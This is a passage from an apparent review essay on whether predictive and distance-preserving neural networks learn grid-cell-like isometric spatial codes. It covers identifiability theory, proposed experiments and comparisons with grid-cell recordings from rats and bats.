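
where z is the code and a and b are constants. The correlation between this formula and the measured distances was 0.827. Under a logarithm, going from 2 to 4 units apart adds as much to the code distance as going from 10 to 20. The code therefore orders places by distance without being proportional to it. Isometry concerns only the shortest steps, however, and a fit that pools all directions can't reveal whether some change the code faster than others.

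Gornet and Thomson also tested whether the code distinguishes places that look the same. They built a circular corridor with two identical red rooms and, for comparison, trained an autoencoder to reproduce single images. The autoencoder gave both red rooms the same codes, as any network that receives one image at a time must. The predictive network gave them different codes, and a decoder could read the agent's position from these with an average error of 0.07 units, against 5.0 for the autoencoder. But the predictive network also received past images, which show the room the agent came from, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of predicting future images.

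*Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2018) measured metric structure more directly. The agent, a simulated arm or a point, moved its sensor by setting motor commands. A network encoded the current and next motor commands, then used these two codes and the current sensation to predict the next sensation. Equal changes in the commands did not produce equal movements of the sensor, so the network could not get the geometry of space by copying its input.

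| How the agent explored | Structure of the motor code |
|---|---|
| Surroundings shifted during each movement | No spatial structure |
| Surroundings stayed still | Correct neighbourhoods, uneven distances |
| Surroundings shifted between movements | Correct neighbourhoods, even spacing |

The difference between the last two rows concerns the update rule. In a fixed world, the network can simply learn which sensation belongs to each motor command. If the surroundings shift between movements, the same command produces different sensations, but the effect of a displacement stays constant. Giving equal displacements equal changes in code then helps the network predict in arrangements it hasn't seen. The same structure appeared with a small camera and a 25-dimensional code. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), a later version by the same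 researchers, reaches the same conclusion.

The evenly spaced code may still not be isometric. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compared it with true position only after fitting an affine transformation, which can stretch or shear the whole map. The sheared lattices in Schaeffer and colleagues' network without an isometry loss suggest that a shared update rule is compatible with such distortion.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz also point out that their predictor could in principle work with any motor code that preserves the necessary information. The regular spacing must therefore depend partly on which solutions training tends to find. Wang and colleagues' main run is best compared with the still world, because that run's arena had one fixed sensory field. When the field is fixed, prediction does much less to push the network toward a rule that holds everywhere.

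A further result suggests that image prediction leaves some of the geometry unlearned. In *Self-motion as a structural prior*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next image. In some runs, they also trained the networks to align their codes with the output of a path-integration module. Adding this alignment reduced the error in decoded position by 14.1%, 5.1% and 16.0% in three environments. It also preserved neighbourhoods better on average, and it reduced the image-prediction error by 41.8% where many places looked alike.

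The constraint would have added little if prediction had already supplied everything useful. But Yu and colleagues also trained their path-integration modules on place-cell targets, so the constraint may have added information from position labels as well as self-motion. Their neighbourhood measures assess continuity, and a code could score well on them while changing much faster in one direction than another.

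### When theory guarantees recovery

Identifiability theory is the study of which hidden variables a model must recover if it fits its data perfectly, and how distorted the recovered variables can be. Here the hidden variable is position, and the results differ in how much of its geometry the model must preserve.

The weakest guarantee fits next-observation prediction best. In *Ontic state recovery through prediction*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define a system's state as its responses to every possible measurement. If an encoder gives two states the same code, any predictor using that code will have a worst error, for at least one of them, of at least half the largest difference between the two states on any target measurement. As the targets grow to distinguish all states and the worst prediction error goes to zero, the code must come to distinguish all states too.

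If the code is also continuous and the set of states is compact, the map from states to codes is a homeomorphism, so different places have different codes and nearby places have similar ones. The theorem assumes continuity and does not derive it. A homeomorphism can still stretch some parts of the floor more than others, so the theorem does not establish equal change.

The guarantee can also require many targets. Zhang and colleagues give a bound for finitely many targets that has to hold for every possible encoder. For a two-dimensional set of states such as a floor, halving the leftover error in that bound takes 16 times as many targets.

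In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) study distances in models where a decoder turns a hidden code into data. Two such models can fit the data equally well with differently arranged codes, so straight-line distances between codes depend on the training run. Syrota and colleagues prove that distances measured along the surface of decoded outputs are the same in all equally good models, provided that the decoder is smooth and never gives two codes the same output.

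They also trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. For both handwritten digits and faces, distances along the surface varied less between models than straight-line distances did. Straight-line distances become identifiable only if the modeller restricts the decoder to surfaces without curvature. The theorem, like the readout bound, therefore implies that fitting observations determines geometry in the space of observations but not distances within the code.

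Joint-embedding training has stronger guarantees. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that pulls together the codes of successive views while forcing the codes to follow a Gaussian distribution. They prove that if the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and drift in a simple random way, the best code is a rotation or reflection of them. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances, so this code would be isometric at both short and long range.

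The proof compares how strongly different functions of the hidden variables stay correlated from one view to the next. If successive values of a variable have a correlation of 0.9, the linear part of a code keeps a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part 0.73. Any curvature in the code therefore makes successive codes less alike.

However, an animal's position in a box is not Gaussian, and Klindt and colleagues prove that only a Gaussian distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they consider. For a random walk between reflecting walls a distance L apart, the most persistent pattern is cos(πx/L), which changes fastest in the middle and not at all at the walls. In a box 220 cm wide, such a code would change only 28% as fast 20 cm from a wall as at the centre. Near the middle of the north wall, it would change much more with east-west steps than with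 north-south ones. The theorem also assumes as many code dimensions as hidden variables, whereas Wang and colleagues use 2,048 units for a two-dimensional floor.

The permitted rotation also makes single cells harder to explain. *DSReg* (2026) emphasises that under Klindt and colleagues' conditions, each learned variable may still be a mixture of the true ones, and argues that no criterion based only on the distribution of codes can rule this out. A theory can therefore guarantee distances without determining the firing pattern of any unit.

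Contrastive learning has a comparable result. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that a common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, recovers the hidden variables up to an orthogonal transformation, which again preserves distances. The proof assumes that the variables lie on a sphere. In *InfoNCE* (2024), Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues identify another assumption, that the two members of a similar pair typically differ by the same amount in every hidden direction. When some directions vary more than others, the standard loss can lose information about the more variable ones. Their alternative loss learns a separate weight for each direction and recovers the variables up to rotations among those that vary equally.

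For an animal, similar pairs would be successive moments, so this assumption concerns its movements. Suppose it usually runs twice as far east-west as north-south in each time step. In the model of Rusak and colleagues, the likelihood of a pair depends on distance measured relative to the typical change in each direction. If ordinary distances in the code matched that likelihood, the code would change twice as much per centimetre northward as eastward. It would be uniform relative to the animal's typical movement but would distort physical distances. Wang and colleagues' simulated animal chooses directions evenly in the open but turns to run along the walls, so the assumption would hold only away from the walls.

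### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most direct test is to measure the local metric of a network that Wang and colleagues have already trained. At each place, one would estimate how the average code changes per centimetre east and per centimetre north, and put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix J. The 2 × 2 matrix

G = JᵀJ

then gives the squared rate of change in every direction. Under the isometry condition of Xu and colleagues, G would be s² times the identity matrix at every place. If its two eigenvalues were 9 and 4, the code would change 1.5 times as fast in one direction as in the direction at right angles to it.

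The choice of baseline matters more than the measurement, because the sensations already have a ratio of about 1.04 away from the walls, and an untrained network with random weights might inherit much of that. One can credit prediction only if training brings the code closer to isometry than these baselines, or makes it isometric near the walls, where the input is not. One would have to analyse the two halves of the network and the grid-like units separately. Noise also adds to every squared distance and can make an uneven code look even, so the estimate should multiply differences from two independent sets of visits instead of squaring the differences from one set. A researcher could use the same recordings to evaluate Schaeffer and colleagues' separation, path invariance and isometry losses on a network that was never trained on them.

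Stretching the sensory field would test whether the metric comes from sensations or self-motion. One could smooth the noise over 20 cm from east to west but 10 cm from north to south, and train a new network in the same square arena. Sensations would then change half as fast with distance from east to west as from north to south, while the speed input would still measure true distance. The lattices should be stretched about twofold from east to west if their geometry comes from the sensations, and stay regular if it comes from self-motion. Since a stretched lattice has a poor grid score, the analysis would have to compress each rate map by various amounts before scoring it. Repeating the experiment without the motion input would show whether that input affects the result.

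A stretched sensory field tests how the map acquires its metric. Stretching the enclosure after training, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work, would instead test how an existing map responds to a change.

Making distant places look alike would separate similarity of sensation from nearness in space. Suppose two patches of floor, each 60 cm across and on opposite sides of the arena, produce identical sensations. Deep inside them, the next observation is the same in both, so a network can give them the same codes without immediately increasing its prediction error. Telling the patches apart helps prediction only as the animal leaves. Schaeffer and colleagues' separation loss would push the codes apart everywhere, because it uses true positions. If the predictive network also keeps them apart, it must be carrying information about the route, and resetting its state inside a patch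 should remove the difference. The lattice of a grid-like unit would continue through both patches as if they looked different if it were based on self-motion, but would repeat the same arrangement of fields in each if it were based on sensations.

A separate test could show whether the same update rule applies across the arena. One could fit a matrix on the western half that converts the average code at each place into the code 2 cm further north, then apply it in the eastern half. The matrix should still work for grid-like units if they form the local coordinate system that Wang and colleagues propose, but not for place-like units, because those with fields in the east are silent in the fitting data. Repeating the test on a second network, trained while the sensory field is shifted between journeys, as Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz shifted their agent's surroundings, would show whether a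 changing world makes the rule more general.

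## How the models compare with recordings from animals

Real grid cells nearly preserve local distance in a plain box, but walls, landmarks and rewards can distort their maps. A strict isometry loss does not explain these distortions, while a network that learns from sensory input might reproduce some of them. Wang and colleagues simulated several recording experiments, and their network's patterns often resemble the recorded ones. However, other models or the way the simulation supplies sensory input could also produce most of these matches.

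### Do real grid cells preserve local distance?

The best evidence for a regular code comes from recordings of many cells at once. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, identified six grid modules in three rats. In an open box, the joint activity of each module lay on a torus, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' trained network. The torus persisted when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, and in five of the six modules during REM sleep. Cells also fired at similar positions on the torus in both environments. The correlation between a cell's toroidal maps in the box and on the track averaged 0.79, compared with 0.01 in shuffled data.

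Finding a torus in grid-cell activity does not show that the code is isometric, because stretching a torus changes distances on it but not its topology. On the wagon-wheel track, the cells' firing fields no longer formed strictly regular lattices on the floor, but the population activity still formed a torus.

Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025), in *Hexagons all the way down*, studied local distance directly. They modelled each cell n as a perfect lattice made from three waves at 60°:

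gₙ(x) = 1/3 + (2/9) Σ cos(k_j·(x − φₙ)), summed over the three waves.

All the cells share the wave vectors k_j, and training changes only their phases φₙ. With G = JᵀJ as the local metric, the loss is

L = ∫ [(G_xx − σ)² + (G_yy − σ)² + 2G_xy²] dx,

which is zero when the code changes equally in every direction and at every place. With fewer than seven cells, the loss hardly fell. With seven it fell by twelve orders of magnitude, and the phases settled at the centre and corners of a regular hexagon.

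Multiplying out G shows why seven cells are necessary. One part of G is the same at every place and in every direction. The rest varies across the floor as a sum of waves, whose wave vectors q are the differences between members of the set {0, ±k₁, ±k₂, ±k₃}. The strength of each wave is proportional to the size of

Σ exp(i q·φₙ), summed over the cells,

so this sum must be zero for every q. Now make a list for each of the seven members a of the set, with one entry exp(i a·φₙ) per cell. The sums are zero only if the seven lists, treated as vectors, are all at right angles to one another. That is impossible if they have fewer than seven entries.

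Phases matter less in modules with more cells. With random phases, the squared rate of change in a given direction typically varies across the floor by about 11% for 105 ideal cells and 3.5% for 1,000.

The model predicts that a real module's phases are more evenly spread than random ones, and that the length of its code vector is constant across the floor. Schøyen and colleagues compared the model with Gardner and colleagues' data. In one module, from which they used 105 cells, the code changed about equally along both axes of the box, and the phases were more dispersed than expected by chance. But across nine modules, the recorded codes were not significantly more isometric than versions with shuffled phases (p = 0.25). This result doesn't support a special arrangement of phases, but it isn't strong evidence against isometry either, because random phases already make a large module nearly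 isometric.

### Sheared lattices and trapezoidal rooms

*Distorting the metric fabric of the cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2015) describes two studies of rats in square boxes. Both found rows of firing fields tilted slightly from parallel with a wall, by 7.4° in Stensola and colleagues' recordings and 8.8° in Krupic and colleagues'. Stensola and colleagues also found that lattices became compressed in one direction as the rats grew familiar with the box, so that the six fields around a central one formed an ellipse instead of a circle. According to the Kavli Foundation's *Reality is Distorted in Brain's Maps*, shearing a regular lattice along one wall reproduces both the ellipse and a tilt of 7.5°.

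A shear that tilts a row by 7.5° from its original right angle to the wall is a moderate departure from isometry. It makes a previously isometric code change about 14% faster in one direction than in the perpendicular one.

Krupic and colleagues found greater distortion in a trapezoidal enclosure. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* describes how the grids there became less regular, especially on the narrow side. Cheng (2015), in *A new direction for grid cells*, argues that this makes grid cells unsuitable for measuring distance travelled. That conclusion assumes that nothing corrects for the distortion. Schøyen and colleagues point out that another group of cells could encode the distortion, although the grid code alone would then no longer be a complete metric.

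Gardner and colleagues note that landmarks and reward locations can also distort grids. Adding a reward doesn't change physical distances, so an isometry loss based on them can't explain the reward's effect. Schøyen and colleagues obtained elliptical patterns by training codes to preserve a distorted metric, but what determines that metric in an animal is unknown. Next-observation prediction could explain the reward's effect if the reward changes what the animal senses or how it moves, but nobody seems to have simulated this.

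### A regular lattice that re-anchors

Some distortion may come from averaging. Suppose a grid cell in a familiar box 100 cm wide has fields 15 and 85 cm from the west wall. An experimenter then moves the east wall in to make the box 70 cm wide. If the lattice keeps its usual distance from whichever wall the rat touched last, the cell fires 15 cm from the west wall after a visit to that wall and 55 cm from it after a visit to the east wall. A map averaged over both cases has fields 40 cm apart, although the lattice spacing is still 70 cm.

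Keinath, Epstein and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Environmental deformations dynamically shift the grid cell spatial metric*, found such shifts in recordings from two earlier studies of deformed boxes. They made separate rate maps according to the last wall the rat had touched. In 313 of 390 comparisons, the map matched the familiar-box map better when they aligned the two by that wall than by the opposite wall. Separating the data also reduced the apparent rescaling. When the box shrank, firing fields became longer in the compressed direction, whereas true rescaling should shorten them. True rescaling still fitted some maps better, so re-anchoring is probably not the whole explanation.

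Recordings in virtual environments also suggest that the internal code and its alignment with the world can change separately. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that, in mice on a virtual track, the torus stayed the same while its alignment with the track shifted. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* reports that landmarks influence the activity without fully determining it. When animals returned to a virtual environment after visiting others, their grid cells formed a different map about half the time.

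If re-anchoring is common, local isometry could hold between encounters with walls and still fail in the average rate map. In a familiar, undeformed square, though, all the walls should anchor the grid to the same phase, so re-anchoring explains the sheared lattices less well, and they presumably have another cause.

### The hairpin maze

Derdikman, one of Wang's co-authors, had earlier recorded grid cells in rodents as they explored an open field, ran through a hairpin maze in the same space, and returned to the open field. In the maze, the grid maps broke into separate pieces in different corridors. Wang and colleagues simulated this with ten parallel corridors. The simulated grid-like patterns also fragmented, then gradually recovered in the open arena.

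Wang and colleagues continued to update the network's weights in every phase of their simulations, although they describe the simulations as working "without retraining". The maze simulation had four phases of 100,000 updates each. At the default settings, each phase contained at least 148 days of simulated movement, summed across the 256 paths that the network trained on in parallel. The simulation therefore can't show whether a fixed network would fragment its map on entering the maze, or how quickly an animal's map should change.

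Part of the fragmentation is already in the input, because sensory similarity follows the maze's corridors before the network learns anything. Wang and colleagues used the same random noise for the maze and the open arena but did not let the smoothing cross the maze walls. For a channel smoothed over 10 cm, two points 4 cm apart in the open arena have a correlation of 0.96. If a maze wall separates the two points and no opening is nearby, the correlation is close to zero.

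The input also helps explain why place-like units kept their positions, a result that Wang and colleagues present as a prediction for animals. The maze's corridors are at most 22 cm wide. With the same 10 cm smoothing, a channel's values at corresponding places in the maze and the open arena correlate at about 0.9 in the middle of a corridor and 0.7 beside a wall. A unit that responds to particular sensations would therefore tend to fire at the same place in both.

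A loss based on straight-line distance would work against fragmentation. Suppose two points are 4 cm apart on opposite sides of a wall, 150 cm from the opening that connects their corridors. Schaeffer and colleagues' path invariance loss would treat them as the same place and pull their codes together. If the loss used walking distance instead, the points would be about 3 m apart, and the separation loss would push their codes apart. The map would then have to fragment at the wall, even without any sensory prediction.

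Path integration makes fragmentation harder to explain. If the same movement always changes the code in the same way, walking 150 cm up one corridor and 150 cm back down the next should produce almost the same code as if the wall were absent. The grid in rodents may fragment because it re-anchors at the turns or because errors accumulate along the corridors.

The clearest control would smooth the sensory input across the walls while still confining the simulated animal to the corridors. If the lattices still fragmented, the cause would have to be the restricted movement or the network's use of it. If they stayed whole, the original fragmentation would be due mostly to the sensory input.

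### Removing a wall and connecting two rooms

In the wall-removal simulation, Wang and colleagues trained the network in one room, then in the room next door, and finally in the combined space. The lattices in the two rooms were independent at first and merged into one after the wall was removed. Place-like units kept their firing fields. Wang and colleagues offer both results as predictions, but experimenters had already studied this kind of change. "Integration of grid maps in merged environments", an earlier study cited in *Grid Cells, Border Cells and Discrete Complex Analysis* (2023), would be a natural comparison.

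This simulation is more informative than the maze because removing the wall changes the sensations mainly near where it stood. Further away, the input is stable, so stable place-like units are expected. But two independent lattices can become one only if at least one of them changes throughout its room, including where the sensations stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the grid-like units do more than respond to local input.

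Continued training could also cause lattices to drift. A useful control would be to train the network for the same number of updates with the wall in place, alternating between the rooms. Even if the merging depends on removing the wall, that wouldn't show that prediction is needed, because a distance loss trained on the combined space should also favour one continuous map.

Wang and colleagues simulated two rooms connected by a corridor, following an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues that tested whether grid cells form a separate map of each room or a global map of both. Early in training, the model's patterns were ordered within each room but not across them. Later, some units developed lattices that lined up across both rooms and the corridor, resembling the experimental findings. Other units remained ordered only locally, and their orientations drifted from place to place. Wang and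 colleagues suggest that errors accumulate on the long route between the rooms. But the simulated rooms produced different sensory input, so the network could recognise each one directly. If the input were identical in both rooms, a global map would depend more on memory of the route.

### Bats flying in three dimensions

In *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in bats flying freely through a 5.8 × 4.6 × 2.7 m room. Of 125 neurons, 66 had at least ten firing fields. These fields did not form a three-dimensional lattice. Only three cells significantly fitted one type of hexagonal packing, about as many as expected by chance, and none fitted another type. But 14 or 20 of the 66 cells, depending on the statistical control, had unusually regular distances between neighbouring fields.

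Grid-cell firing fields in rats are also arranged less regularly away from a horizontal floor. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes recordings from rats in a climbing maze, where the fields were consistent with a random arrangement. In *Altered neural odometry in the vertical dimension*, 100 of 148 cells met the criteria for grid cells on the floor, but only 15 did on a vertical wall, where firing fields were also much larger. An isometry loss that treats all physical directions alike doesn't predict this difference between floor and wall.

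The evidence from bats has since become more complicated. Qi and Yartsev (2026) found in *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* that individual flights stay close to two-dimensional planes. On such a plane, a hexagonal lattice described the firing of single cells well, and the joint activity of cells in a module showed signs of a torus. Combining flights on different planes into one three-dimensional map could hide this regularity.

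Wang and colleagues trained a network on random flights through a cube and found grid-like units with local order but no global lattice. These units qualitatively resemble Ginosar and colleagues' recordings, and applying their test of neighbour distances to the network would make the comparison more exact. Local order doesn't require prediction, since Ginosar and colleagues also reproduced it with a model that treats firing fields as particles that repel one another at short distances and attract at longer ones. The same model produced hexagonal lattices in two dimensions.

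Qi and Yartsev's finding suggests a harder test. One could train the predictive network on flights that follow planes, as real bats' flights do, and analyse its units separately for each plane. If the network models grid cells well, its units should show hexagonal patterns that are not visible in the combined three-dimensional map.

### Place cells before grid cells

In developing rats, place cells appear before grid cells. The corresponding units in Wang and colleagues' network appeared in the same order, plausibly because, at first, filling in masked sensations reduces the error more than predicting movement does.

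However, the way Wang and colleagues measured when each type of unit appeared also favours place-like units. They recorded when there were first more than five units of each type. Five is less than 2% of the average final number of place-like units but 17% of the average for grid-like units, so place-like units would probably pass this threshold first even if both types developed at the same relative rate. Comparing when each type reached half its final number would be fairer.

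Models with place-cell targets are also consistent with place cells developing before grid cells, because these models assume that place cells already exist when grid cells form. The predictive network has the advantage of producing both cell types itself.

### The four basic facts

The models also differ in how many of the basic facts about grid cells they reproduce.

| Model family | Hexagonal tuning | Shifted copies within a module | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
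|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets | Yes, at suitable settings | Yes | Usually one | Not reported |
| Contrastive losses, Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes, with the isometry loss | Yes | Yes | Impossible in this design |
| Isometry with place-cell targets, Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within preset groups | Groups set by the modeller | Not reported |
| Distance preservation alone, Pettersen and colleagues | Yes | No, two orientations | No | No |
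| Distance preservation with path integration, Pettersen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| One matrix per movement, Dorrell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, at suitable settings | Impossible in this design |
| Successor representation | Some patterns, depending on the graph | No | No | No |
| Next-observation prediction, Wang and colleagues | Some units | Unclear | No | Not reported |

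By this measure, next-observation prediction does worse than the better distance-based models, though it needs less spatial information. A search for a torus would help show whether its grid-like units form a true module. Schøyen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 20 cells with random phases are enough to form a torus, so the 58 grid-like units in Wang and colleagues' main run should suffice if they belong to a single module.

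Prediction is most likely to show an advantage in modelling conjunctive cells, because predicting the next observation favours a code that depends on direction of travel as well as position. Gomez and colleagues reported conjunctive units in their network. Plotting a separate rate map for each direction of travel could show whether any of Wang and colleagues' units fire on a lattice mainly when the simulated animal moves in one direction.
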